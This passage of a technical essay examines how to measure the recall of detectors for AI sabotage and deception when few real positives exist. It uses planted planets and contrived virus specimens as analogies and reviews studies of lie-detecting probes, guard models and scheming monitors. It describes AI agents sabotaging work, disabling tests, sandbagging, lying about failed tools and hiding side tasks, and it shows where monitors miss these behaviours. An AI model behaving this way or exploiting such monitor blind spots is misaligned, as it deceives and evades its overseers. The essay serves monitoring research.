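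The method needs a fair number of real labels. The main experiments used 500 real cases, each as the centre of a region. With the simulation settings, which give about 80% confidence, *B* is at least 4 percentage points for 500 regions. With four real positives, it would be at least 45 points, and the limit would usually be worthless.

When the detector has caught every known positive, the theorem also can't show that it misses any real ones, however many generated positives it misses. Each region then contains one real case, which the detector got right, so any error on a generated case in that region adds equally to *E* and to ε, and the two cancel.

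The method worked well within its limitations. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, one model's true error was 10.7%. The method's lower limit was 10.1%, while the plain error rate on generated cases was 18.6%. On census data, the plain rate was too low for some models and too high for others, so developers couldn't correct it by always adjusting in one direction.

However, the team trained its generator on the same large real dataset that it used to calculate the true error. It reports that the method still worked with smaller training sets, and recommends several hundred real labels. It has not tested the method on text or images.

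*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues) also builds synthetic test data from real examples. It trains a generator on the real test set and uses it to produce more cases from small subgroups. These cases add no new information about the world, but they can still improve estimates for a small subgroup, because the generator applies patterns it learned from the whole dataset. If it learns those patterns badly, it adds errors of its own. If the test set had no positives, the generator would have no examples from which to learn what positives look like.

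Generated cases may be more reliable for ranking a detector's recall across groups than for estimating it. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a detector's recall on generated and real scans for ten groups of patients, and the groups ranked in the same order on both sets. Even so, they recommend synthetic data "only as a rank-order identifier, not as an absolute estimator". The test was also a favourable one, because the generator had trained on about 72% of the scans in the pool that supplied the real reference set.

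Developers can see where a detector is weak by ranking the kinds of positives by recall. Ranking detectors by overall recall is less reliable, because the order may depend on how the kinds are weighted. The detector with recalls of 85%, 40% and 7%, from the easiest kind to the hardest, has a higher overall recall than one with 60%, 50% and 40% when most positives are easy (68% against 56%). When most are hard, its overall recall is lower (21% against 44%).

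### Planting planets in telescope data

Astronomers have a well-developed way of measuring recall with planted positives. NASA's Kepler space telescope observed nearly 200,000 stars for four years. Software searched the data for transits, the slight, regular dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. Nobody knows how many real planets the software missed, so the Kepler team added artificial transits to the data and counted how many it found. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) calls this the primary way to measure the efficiency of a transit search.

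For each artificial planet, the team chooses an orbit and a size and calculates how strong its signal should be. The team then dims the star's pixels in the recorded images at the right times and runs the software as usual. A planet counts as recovered if the software reports a signal with the same timing.

*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) reports a test with artificial planets planted in one year of data. The software recovered 9,123 of 10,341, or 88%. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) reports a later test of the final software on the full four years, in which it recovered 45,281 of 146,295, or 31%.

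The overall figure in the later test was low because the team deliberately planted many signals too weak to detect, to see where recall begins to fall, not because the software had become worse. It still found 90–95% of strong signals across a wide range of conditions. Both totals depend heavily on the planted mix, and neither is the software's recall on real planets.

The useful result is a curve of recall against signal strength. The software's threshold is 7.1 times the noise level. In theory, it should find 50% of signals at the threshold and 84% of those at 8.1 times the noise level. In the 2015 test, it found only about 26% of signals at the threshold for stars broadly like the Sun, and 12% for other stars. Calculations based on the theory would have greatly overestimated recall for small planets.

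Planting also revealed losses that happened before the search. The software step that removes regular variations in a star's own brightness also removed the signals of some planets with very short orbits, and the software missed about 60% of the signals it should have found with periods between 0.5 and 0.6 days. The team could see this because it had planted the signals in the pixels rather than in the cleaned-up data that the search receives.

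How easily a detector finds the same signal depends on what surrounds it. In the 2020 test, recall for strong signals was about 97% around stars with little slow variation in brightness and 90% around more variable ones. For the faintest stars it was 81%. A test that planted signals only around the less variable stars would have overstated recall for the rest.

After the search, a second stage classifies the detected signals as planets or not. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* reports that this stage passed about 90% of the weakest planted signals that reached it and 98% of the strongest. The recall of the whole process is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the search finds 95% of strong signals and the second stage passes 98% of those, the whole process finds about 93% of strong signals.

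In the 2020 test, the Kepler team also planted negatives to see whether the second stage would reject them. It added 33,978 signals slightly away from the target star and 9,856 that imitated pairs of stars eclipsing each other.

Developers of the sabotage detector could do the same by editing real transcripts so that the agent commits sabotage, then feeding them in at the point where transcripts first enter the system. This would test the recording, the detector and the human reviewers together. Similarly, Anthropic could have found out within days that its bioweapons detectors weren't covering its contractor platforms by planting a few requests on those platforms.

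The developers should also make harmless edits of the same length and style as the planted positives. If the detector flags many of these too, it is probably reacting to signs of editing, and some of its apparent catches don't count as detections. They should record every planted case so that nobody reports one as a real incident or includes it in an estimate of prevalence.

Planting positives can't be as convincing a test for sabotage as it is for planets. A planet's size and orbit determine how it dims its star, so an artificial transit can be almost identical to a real one. No formula describes what an agent's sabotage will look like. Planting a generated example of sabotage gives it realistic surroundings, but the sabotage itself is only as realistic as its author makes it.

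Results from one version of a detector may not apply to the next. According to the 2020 paper, recall varied significantly between versions of the Kepler software, so researchers must use the figures for the version that produced their catalogue. A detector's developers would likewise need to repeat the test after retraining the model or changing its prompt.

### Planting viruses in clinical specimens

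Test makers face a similar shortage at the start of an epidemic, when few patients have the new disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows them to begin with contrived specimens, which they make by adding a known amount of the virus or bacterium to samples from people who don't have it. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Validation of Certain In Vitro Diagnostic Devices for Emerging Pathogens* (2025), explains how to do this.

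The guidance recommends at least 30 contrived positives. At least 20 should contain virus at no more than about twice the test's limit of detection, which is the lowest concentration that the test detects in 95% of attempts. The others should cover the rest of the range. If a test maker adds too much virus, all the specimens are easy to detect, and a poor test can appear to perform well.

Planted positives should also be made from realistic material. The FDA prefers natural specimens, followed by real virus added to real samples, and allows synthetic genetic material only when no virus stocks are available. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some companies validated their tests with synthetic DNA or short fragments of RNA, although the virus carries its genes in long strands of RNA. The FDA asked them to repeat the work with better material. The new results showed that the earlier material had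 made the tests look better than they were and had hidden some unacceptably poor ones.

Generated positives can be easier to detect than real ones. The synthetic fragments contained the sequences the tests targeted but lacked other features that make a real virus harder to detect. Similarly, a generated transcript may contain an obvious act of sabotage without the thousands of lines of ordinary work that would surround it in practice.

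Because contrived specimens have these limits, the FDA typically requires companies to follow up by testing natural specimens once enough patients are available. On its application form, it asks companies to report the numbers of natural and contrived positives separately, and the share of clinical positives that were weak. For tests used outside a laboratory, it also asks for a separate table of results for weak positives near the cut-off.

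In one example from the guidance, a company submitted a COVID-19 test that had detected all 12 of its positive samples. The FDA asked for more, and after another 12 the test had detected only 17 of 24 (71%), so it had missed seven of the second 12. If both batches had been equally difficult, all seven misses would have fallen in the second about one time in 440. The first batch was probably easier, though the guidance presents the case only as a warning about small samples.

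### Reporting recall by difficulty

Both practices imply that developers should report recall separately for each level of difficulty and not rely on a single average. An average over planted cases mostly reflects how many easy cases the developers chose to plant.

Recall by difficulty can also help estimate the unknown weights, if the detector has caught some natural positives. Astronomers use their recall curves this way to estimate how many planets exist. If a detector finds one in four signals of a given strength, each real planet it finds at that strength represents about four that exist.

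Suppose the developers of the sabotage detector plant 200 cases at each of three levels of difficulty. They also sort the 600 confirmed natural cases into the same levels and divide each number by the recall for that level:

| Difficulty | Planted cases flagged | Recall | Natural cases caught | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 170 of 200 | 85% | 510 | 600 |
| Medium | 80 of 200 | 40% | 80 | 200 |
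| Hard | 14 of 200 | 7% | 10 | 143 |
| All | 264 of 600 | 44% | 600 | 943 |

The estimated recall on natural positives is 600/943, or 64%. Average recall on the planted cases is lower, at 44%, because a third of them were hard, compared with an estimated 15% of the natural positives.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the hard cases. The exact 95% interval for 14 out of 200 is about 4% to 11%, so the ten natural cases caught could come from a total of about 90 to 260. Overall recall would then be between 57% and 68%, ignoring chance variation in the other figures. Planting more hard cases would narrow this range, but planting more easy ones would barely affect it.

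The calculation assumes that planted and natural cases at the same level are equally easy to detect. It also fails for any kind of sabotage that the detector never catches. For that kind, the number of natural catches and the recall on planted cases are both zero, so the estimated total is 0/0. A thousand such cases would leave the estimated recall at 64%, although true recall would be about 31%.

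Developers also need a scale of difficulty. Astronomers can calculate the strength of a signal, and laboratories can measure the concentration of a virus, but sabotage in a transcript has no such unit. Developers could use the share of human reviewers who notice the sabotage within ten minutes, or the number of steps across which the agent spreads it. They should assign the difficulty levels before running the detector. If they call a case "hard" because the detector missed it, recall will be 100% on the easy cases and zero on the hard ones, however good the detector is.

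## Why a detector trained on generated positives may recognise the generator

Developers who have too few real positives to test a detector usually also have too few to train it. Many have a language model write the positives and take the negatives from real traffic, which is plentiful. For example, *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained a detector of unsafe queries to a financial search engine, using 500 harmless queries from the engine's logs and 500 unsafe ones generated by a language model.

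A detector trained on generated positives can separate them from negatives by learning what an unsafe query looks like or what the generator's writing looks like. Recognising the generator is often easier, but it doesn't help catch real attackers.

### How style can beat content

Suppose every generated transcript contains some mark of style, such as a stock phrase, and 1% of real transcripts contain it, with or without sabotage. Suppose also that certain content, such as an agent disabling a test, appears in 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. If style and content are otherwise unrelated, three simple detectors would perform as follows:

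| The detector flags transcripts with | Recall on generated positives | False positive rate on real negatives | AUROC on these data | Recall on real positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the style mark | 100% | 1% | 0.995 | 1% |
| the content | 90% | 5% | 0.925 | 90% |
| both | 90% | 0.05% | 0.950 | 0.9% |

The developers can't fill in the last column without real positives. The style detector beats the content detector on everything they can measure. Training favours whatever separates the training data best, so it will favour style.

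The last row shows that a detector can use content and still fail. Every training transcript without the mark is a negative, so a detector that uses both content and the mark will almost always score an unmarked transcript as negative, and it will miss over 99% of real sabotage.

### Why more held-out data doesn't reveal the problem

Testing the style detector on more generated positives would only give a more precise figure for its recall on generated text. The held-out set has the same gaps as the training data:

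| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | none |
| Real | none | 100,000 |

In these data, the generated cases are exactly the positive cases. A detector of generated text and a detector of sabotage would therefore give the same results on every case. Adding more data built the same way would not help tell them apart, because it would still contain no generated negatives and no positives that were not generated.

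*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a game. A language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activations, to recover the true bit. With an ally, the true bit is also the prescribed answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either. With a rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

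One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. On its conversations with rivals, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, so they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but they had about twice as many training examples. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.

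Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B each classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Their accuracy on the held-out ally conversations therefore did not show which probe would work on rival ones.

Aliasing makes failure possible but not certain. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on ally conversations still scored 0.815 and 0.969. The detector from *Fence* classified about 95% of 581 real queries correctly. Even if all its errors were among the 114 unsafe queries, it caught at least 70% of them.

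A style detector would also fail less visibly than Jayabahu's probes. In rival conversations, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, which pushes the probes' AUROC towards zero. A detector that relies on a stock phrase would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on real transcripts, where the phrase is unrelated to sabotage, and reversing its scores wouldn't help. Jayabahu's remedy also requires labelled conversations in which the model lies, and developers without real positives have no equivalent data.

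### The marks a generator leaves

Devanatha, Nathan and Kumar (2025), in *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet*, measured how generated customer-service calls differ from real ones. They used five methods to generate calls in four languages from summaries, topic lists and quality forms of real calls. A language model then rated both sets, and its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

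| Feature | Real calls | Generated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Turns with interactional disfluencies (breaks in the flow of talk) | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Calls rated highly coherent | 50–60% | nearly 90% |
| Calls rated easy to read | 60–80% | 90–100% |

Disfluencies stayed rare even though the prompts asked for them. More capable models produced more realistic sentence complexity and readability, but not more realistic disfluencies. The generated agents were also unrealistically helpful. About 40% of real agents' turns offered no solution, whereas generated agents spent most of their turns solving the problem or explaining a process.

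One formal sentence is only a weak clue that a text was generated, but such clues add up over a long text. A real call of 100 turns would typically have 18 formal turns, and a generated one would have 45. If turns were independent, counting the formal ones would separate the two kinds of call almost perfectly. In practice the separation would be less clean because turns in the same call tend to be alike, but a detector can combine this clue with many others.

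Length and politeness can also mark text as generated. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared real chatbot users with simulated users given the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, and simulated users based on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns.

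A lack of typing errors is a less dependable sign of generated text. *TRACER* (2026) lists it, along with overly neat sentences, among the reasons simulated users fail to pass as human. Liu and colleagues ran a grammar checker on their conversations and found an error rate of 9.17 for real users and about 2 to 3 for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5.2, asked simply to act as a human user, had a rate of 9.91. It still wrote more than four times as much as real users, so a detector could recognise its text by length even though its error rate was close to theirs.

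Generated scenarios can also be too explicit. Simulated customers tend to volunteer all the relevant information at the start, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), and a simulated criminal may similarly explain the crime. When Wu and Wei (2026) had Claude write harmful requests for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, they guarded against this by telling it to "never announce the crime" and rejecting requests that contained words such as "illegal" or "untraceable". A detector that had learned to look for such words would miss harmful requests that avoided them.

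Light editing doesn't remove a generator's marks. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify which of five chatbots wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each text barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal lies in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the texts.

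Language models also write the real transcripts of AI agents, so when a detector is trained to find misbehaviour in them, general signs of machine writing don't separate generated positives from real negatives. But differences between the model that generated the positives and the deployed agent's model still do, and the detector can learn those instead of the misbehaviour. Eliciting positives from the deployed agent itself would avoid most of this problem, though the transcripts would contain signs that the situations were staged.

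### Generated negatives and matched pairs

The simplest check is to have the generator write negatives too. If the sabotage detector flags 1% of real negatives but most of the generated ones, it has learned to recognise the generator. If it flags few of the generated ones, the generator's general style isn't enough to trigger it. The detector may still rely on that style combined with something else, or on patterns that appear only when the generator writes about sabotage.

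Adding generated negatives to the training data would not stop training from favouring a detector that requires both the mark and the content. Every positive in the training data would still have the mark, and this detector would flag 5% of generated negatives and 0.05% of real ones, whereas the content detector would flag 5% of each. The detector that requires both would pass the check while catching 0.9% of real positives.

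A better approach is to train on only generated text for both classes. The generator's mark is then in both, so the detector can't use it to tell them apart. Real negatives remain useful for setting the threshold and measuring false alarms. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used this approach to train detectors for high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions.

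If developers have examples of all four combinations of two properties, they can test directly which property a detector uses. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to tell whether a prompt is a test of the model or an ordinary request. Tests usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and requests are usually conversational. Devbunova first matched the two training sets for prompt length, because tests were typically more than twice as long.

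| Share of prompts flagged as tests | Trained on the usual two combinations | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a rigid format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0% | 100% |
| Conversational requests | 0% | 0% |
| Requests rewritten in a rigid format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format, so its recall fell from 98.8% to zero when the format changed. Training a second probe on all four combinations seems to have fixed this, but that probe may have learned to recognise some of the sources of the text. A language model had rewritten the requests, while the tests in the same format came from published benchmarks, and all the conversational tests came from one dataset.

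Matched pairs control for more properties at once. The two requests in each of Wu and Wei's pairs share most of their words. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version asks the same about stage money. A detector that relies on topic, length or tone will give both requests about the same score, so it will rank the harmful one higher about half the time. A detector that ranks the harmful request higher in nearly every pair is responding to something in the few words that differ.

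The wording of paired examples can also contain shortcuts. Among some 523,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Wu and Wei edited many of the pairs, but a difference of 7,377 remained. In their pairs of true and false statements about people's given names, a model that read one statement at a time could tell true from false with an AUROC of 0.85, because the spelling gave clues. For example, the true statement gave Genichi Kawakami's given name as Gen'ichi, and the false one gave it as Angelo.

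### Leaving out a generator, then a kind

Developers can also train the detector on positives from several generators and test it on positives from another. If recall drops sharply, the detector has learned marks specific to the generators it was trained on. The omitted generator should come from a different company, because one that differs only in size or sampling settings would make the check too easy. Sun and colleagues' method identified which of four sizes of the same model had written a text only 59.8% of the time, and it could hardly distinguish texts generated by one model with different sampling settings.

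Even if recall holds up, the detector may still depend on features that generators share. Many generators produce formal, neat text, so a detector that had learned to flag polished text would pass.

Training on several generators doesn't reliably fix this either. When Checkervarty pooled text from four generators, AUROC rose steadily for high-stakes situations and hardly changed for harmful replies. For instruction-following, training on the pooled text did worse than training on text from one of the generators alone on four of six test sets.

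To check whether a detector has learned something general, developers can leave one kind of positive out of training, such as all transcripts in which an agent disables a test, and then evaluate the detector on that kind. In Checkervarty's experiments, the detector of high-stakes situations kept 95% of its improvement in AUROC on a kind of conversation after that kind had been removed from training. The instruction-following detector kept about two-thirds. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the detector recognises the generator, because the kinds may have little in common. In that case, the developers need examples of each.

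Testing on generated data probably overstates how well a detector works. Checkervarty trained instruction-following detectors on conversations of one kind and tested them on the other kinds. The median AUROC was 0.80 when all the conversations were generated and 0.59 when all were real. The real sets were smaller, which may explain part of the gap, but the generated kinds may also resemble one another more than the real ones do.

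### Telling generated text from real text

Another check is to train a separate model to tell generated text from real text. Both sets should contain only negatives, because if the generated text contains sabotage and the real text doesn't, the model can tell them apart by detecting the sabotage.

Lakara and colleagues ran into this problem when they had one language model try to tell real queries from generated ones and used its explanations to improve the generator. When they also let the process revise that model's instructions, the instructions gradually shifted from how a query was written to whether it was harmful. Every generated query in their data was harmful and every real one was harmless, so judging harm also gave the right answer. They stopped revising the instructions.

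If the model succeeds on negatives alone, the developers still need to check whether the detector uses the same marks. They can rank real negatives by how generated they look. If those that look most generated also get the highest sabotage scores, the detector is probably relying on the marks.

If a model fails to tell real text from generated text, that proves little, especially if it wasn't trained for the task. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a language model scored real user messages and close reconstructions of them on how much they resembled a user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, lower in 11.8% and the same in the rest. A model trained to tell them apart would probably do better.

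### Word counts and false alarms

A word-count baseline is a simple model that uses only how often each word occurs. If it does as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector uses anything beyond vocabulary. Wu and Wei found that on many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label.

The LessWrong post *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor* describes detectors trained to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be harmful. A neural network had an AUROC of 0.599 and a word counter 0.591. The author then shuffled the labels among answers to the same question, so that only the question's topic could help predict them, and the AUROC was still 0.569. So topic accounted for about 70% of the neural network's small advantage over chance.

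A baseline can do well for a legitimate reason, because some offences have their own vocabulary. The developers should check which words it relies on. The name of a nerve agent is a fair clue to a request for help with chemical weapons, but "certainly" isn't. If the baseline does badly, single words don't distinguish the positives from the negatives, though structure or word order still might. Removing the easy cases may not improve the detector. When Checkervarty dropped the training examples that a word-count model separated most easily, average AUROC didn't change measurably.

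The last check is to read the real negatives with the highest scores. The detector is probably reacting to style if these are polished or formulaic texts unrelated to sabotage, and to relevant content if they are near misses, such as a transcript in which an agent disabled a test because the user asked it to. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which trained its detectors on generated conversations, reports that humour and signalling words could mislead them. Readers may also find real sabotage among the supposed negatives, which would be more valuable than any of these checks. But they see only texts that the detector scores highly, so even if the false alarms are near misses, the detector may still miss real sabotage written in another style.

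### What remains unknown

A detector can pass every check and still have low recall, because the generated positives may misrepresent the offence. Suppose the content detector flags disabled tests, which appear in 90% of generated positives but only 30% of real ones, because real agents mostly sabotage their work in other ways. Its recall on real positives is then 30%. Because it ignores style, it still treats generated and real negatives alike, ranks matched pairs correctly and does well on text from a new generator that produces the same kind of sabotage.

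Natural positives can expose both problems, but they expose pure reliance on style sooner. A detector with 90% recall is 90 times as likely to catch a given real positive as the style detector, so a single catch nearly rules out pure reliance on style. But it is only three times as likely to catch it as a detector with 30% recall, and it would take four independent catches in a row to raise that ratio to 81.

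## How detectors trained on constructed data performed on other data

Several experiments have measured how detectors trained or tuned on constructed data perform on other kinds of data. Most of the test positives were also elicited or generated, so these experiments provide weaker evidence than a test on natural positives, but much better evidence than a test on a held-out set from the same generator.

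### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies elicited from language models. They first asked a model a question neutrally to learn what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example after telling it to protect a client's image. If the second answer contradicted the stated belief, GPT-5 decided whether it was a lie. This gave about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings and eight model families. The lies included false statements of fact, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion), sandbagging (hiding an ability) and false accounts of how a model had reached its answer.

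The team fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on about 5,000 examples covering half the kinds of lie, then tested them on both halves, with equal numbers of lies and truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds in the training data but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same models without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

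A generator's writing style is unlikely to explain this failure, because the truths and the lies mostly came from the same models. The detectors seem to have learned the form of each setting instead. Training on cases where a model denied an ability involving ASCII text helped detect cases where a model deliberately played bad chess, and both involve a claim of inability. Training on false statements of fact didn't help detect lies told in a role. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies could hardly detect sandbagging.

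Some of these lies may also have been impossible for the detectors to learn. In one setting, a star next to a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the model has no access to the real cause of its choice, training it to answer "did you lie?" can't give it that access. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the original ones.

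Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when asked whether a conversation contained a lie. That figure appears to be for detecting its own lies, so it may not come from the same transcripts as the Gemma results. A prompted language model also supplied the labels, which probably favours detectors that work the same way.

### Failures missing from the training data

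*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured recall instead of AUROC for guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have already been trained on most known failures, so the team trained its own on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. A language model wrote the replies in the training data, with instructions to be harmful to a chosen degree.

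The test positives for the seven omitted kinds were mostly generated or came from existing research datasets. The team set each threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data. It then tried adding two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts a text badly. The other measures how far a conversation's internal activations lie from those of the safe conversations, using a statistic called the Mahalanobis distance. The combined score is

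combined score = guard model's score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The team chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations. For guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Test positives | Recall of the guard model | Recall with both unfamiliarity scores added |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful replies | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Replies that try to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
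| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| **Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds** | **31.3%** | **39.2%** |

The last row is not in the paper, which reports averages of 38.8% and 45.7% with the familiar harmful replies included. Leaving those replies out lowers the guard model's average recall by more than seven percentage points, about as much as the unfamiliarity scores added.

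The failures with tools show how a detector can learn the wrong rule from correct labels. In the training data, every tool call succeeded and every conversation with tool calls was safe. The guard model apparently learned that conversations with tool calls are safe, and it almost never flagged one in which a call failed and the assistant pretended it had worked.

The gains from the unfamiliarity scores are hard to interpret because every conversation in the seven test sets was unfamiliar and a positive. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have perfect recall on these sets without recognising any harm. Feng and colleagues checked for this with harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% with the Mahalanobis score added and 10.9% with the perplexity score added.

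Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis score cut its false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% without changing average recall. Developers could repeat this for each harmless kind of traffic that causes false alarms. But the threshold's 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar conversations, and developers can't know in advance how much future traffic will be unfamiliar.

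### Where generated data worked

Checkervarty's experiments provide the strongest evidence in favor of generated training data, at least for some concepts. Checkervarty trained probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction-following, each on 10 to 590 conversations from one of four generators. The tests used 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The high-stakes positives were existing chats, medical records and records of tool use that a language model had rated as high-stakes. Most of the other positives came from pairs of good and bad replies built from existing datasets.

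| | High-stakes | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC after 80 generated samples, by generator | 0.91–0.93 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.60–0.80 |
| AUROC after 590 generated samples, by generator | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
| Median AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others, generated data | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| The same, real data | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

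A few dozen generated conversations were nearly enough to train probes for high-stakes situations, and training on one kind of conversation largely carried over to other kinds. Probes for instruction-following needed several times as many samples, and training on one kind helped much less with the rest. A plausible reason is that high-stakes situations share obvious content, such as illness or danger, while instruction-following depends on how the reply relates to the instruction, and a reply can fail in many unrelated ways.

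Two features of the set-up helped the probes. First, the generation prompts for the first two rows of the table described the kinds of conversation in the tests. When the generators received only a definition of the concept and an example, the instruction-following probes reached just 0.67–0.79 after 590 samples. Second, Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training, which a developer with no natural positives couldn't do.

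The averages also obscure weaker performance on some kinds of data. With 590 samples, the high-stakes probes averaged at least 0.96 on chats and two kinds of medical text but only 0.82 on records of tool use, which is the most relevant figure for monitoring AI agents.

Generating more training conversations didn't always help. When Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations of the same kind as the test, their fitted curves levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.99–1.00. With generated conversations of the same kind, they levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept. The remaining gap came from how the generator portrayed that kind of conversation, so generating more of them couldn't close it.

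Storf and colleagues found a similar limit for detectors of scheming. They tuned prompted language models on their 2,000 generated transcripts and tested them on 7,500 more realistic ones, half of them positives. They elicited the positives by giving agents in real software environments a secret harmful task, and used programs to check whether the agents had carried it out. They measured performance by partial AUROC, which here is the average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20%.

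Choosing the best combination of 15 prompts and three models on the generated data gave a partial AUROC of about 0.86 on the test, where random scores would give 0.10, so the generated transcripts were useful. Further rewriting of the best prompts, by people or by software, mostly brought no improvement and sometimes made the test results worse, as the prompts adapted to quirks of the generated data. Only one round of human refinement, on one of the two generated datasets, clearly improved the results.

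The difference between generated and realistic transcripts probably isn't the whole explanation, because a detector that the team tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the test's own environments still reached only 0.81. The team tuned it with a search over prompts and a single round of refinement, so more thorough tuning might have produced a better result.

### From written falsehoods to sabotage by agents

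In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made the largest change between training and test data. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from the FIBS dataset and tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents. FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of which contain a statement the model has reason to know is false. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the team added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply.

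In the tests, an agent worked on an ordinary task, and in some runs it was also instructed to complete a hidden side task, so the positives were elicited. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the steps of each run. The first step it judged to be part of the side task and every later step in that run counted as positives. Earlier steps and all steps in honest runs counted as negatives. The team left out side-task runs in which Haiku found no sabotage, which may have removed some of the subtlest cases.

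After each step, the team asked the agent whether it had done anything it shouldn't have, filled in the answer "No" and then the answer "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two. In the paper's main comparison, the probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of environments. The strongest detectors that read only the agents' visible actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The BashArena figures are for an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-397B, and the probe scored higher, 0.991, on one built on Kimi K3. Results on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew and showed no sign of levelling off at 153,000 transcripts.

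This is impressive transfer, since most of the training data were simple question-and-answer exchanges. But the probes read the activations of an agent that had been explicitly instructed to do the side task, and a real saboteur might have no such instruction in its context. Detecting the instruction wouldn't have been enough for a high score, because the negatives included earlier steps from the same runs, but the instruction could still have made the later steps easier to recognise.

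The wording of the question also mattered. On BashArena, asking "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" raised AUROC by up to 0.12 compared with asking whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. The first question describes exactly how the test was staged, and developers who don't know what form sabotage will take can't tailor a question so closely.

Other tests used positives that were closer to natural ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, on which such models are known to make false statements without being told to lie. For every model except the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the test included only answers that a language model judged to be clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so it left out the ambiguous answers that a detector would encounter in use.

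The team also tested the probe on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, measuring how well it separated these denials from denials of goals the models didn't have. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.83 and 0.81 for two more, and 0.63 for one trained to hide its ability in mathematics. For that last model, AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its hidden behaviour. The team suspects that without such an example the model doesn't believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe shouldn't flag it.

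### Adding a few real positives

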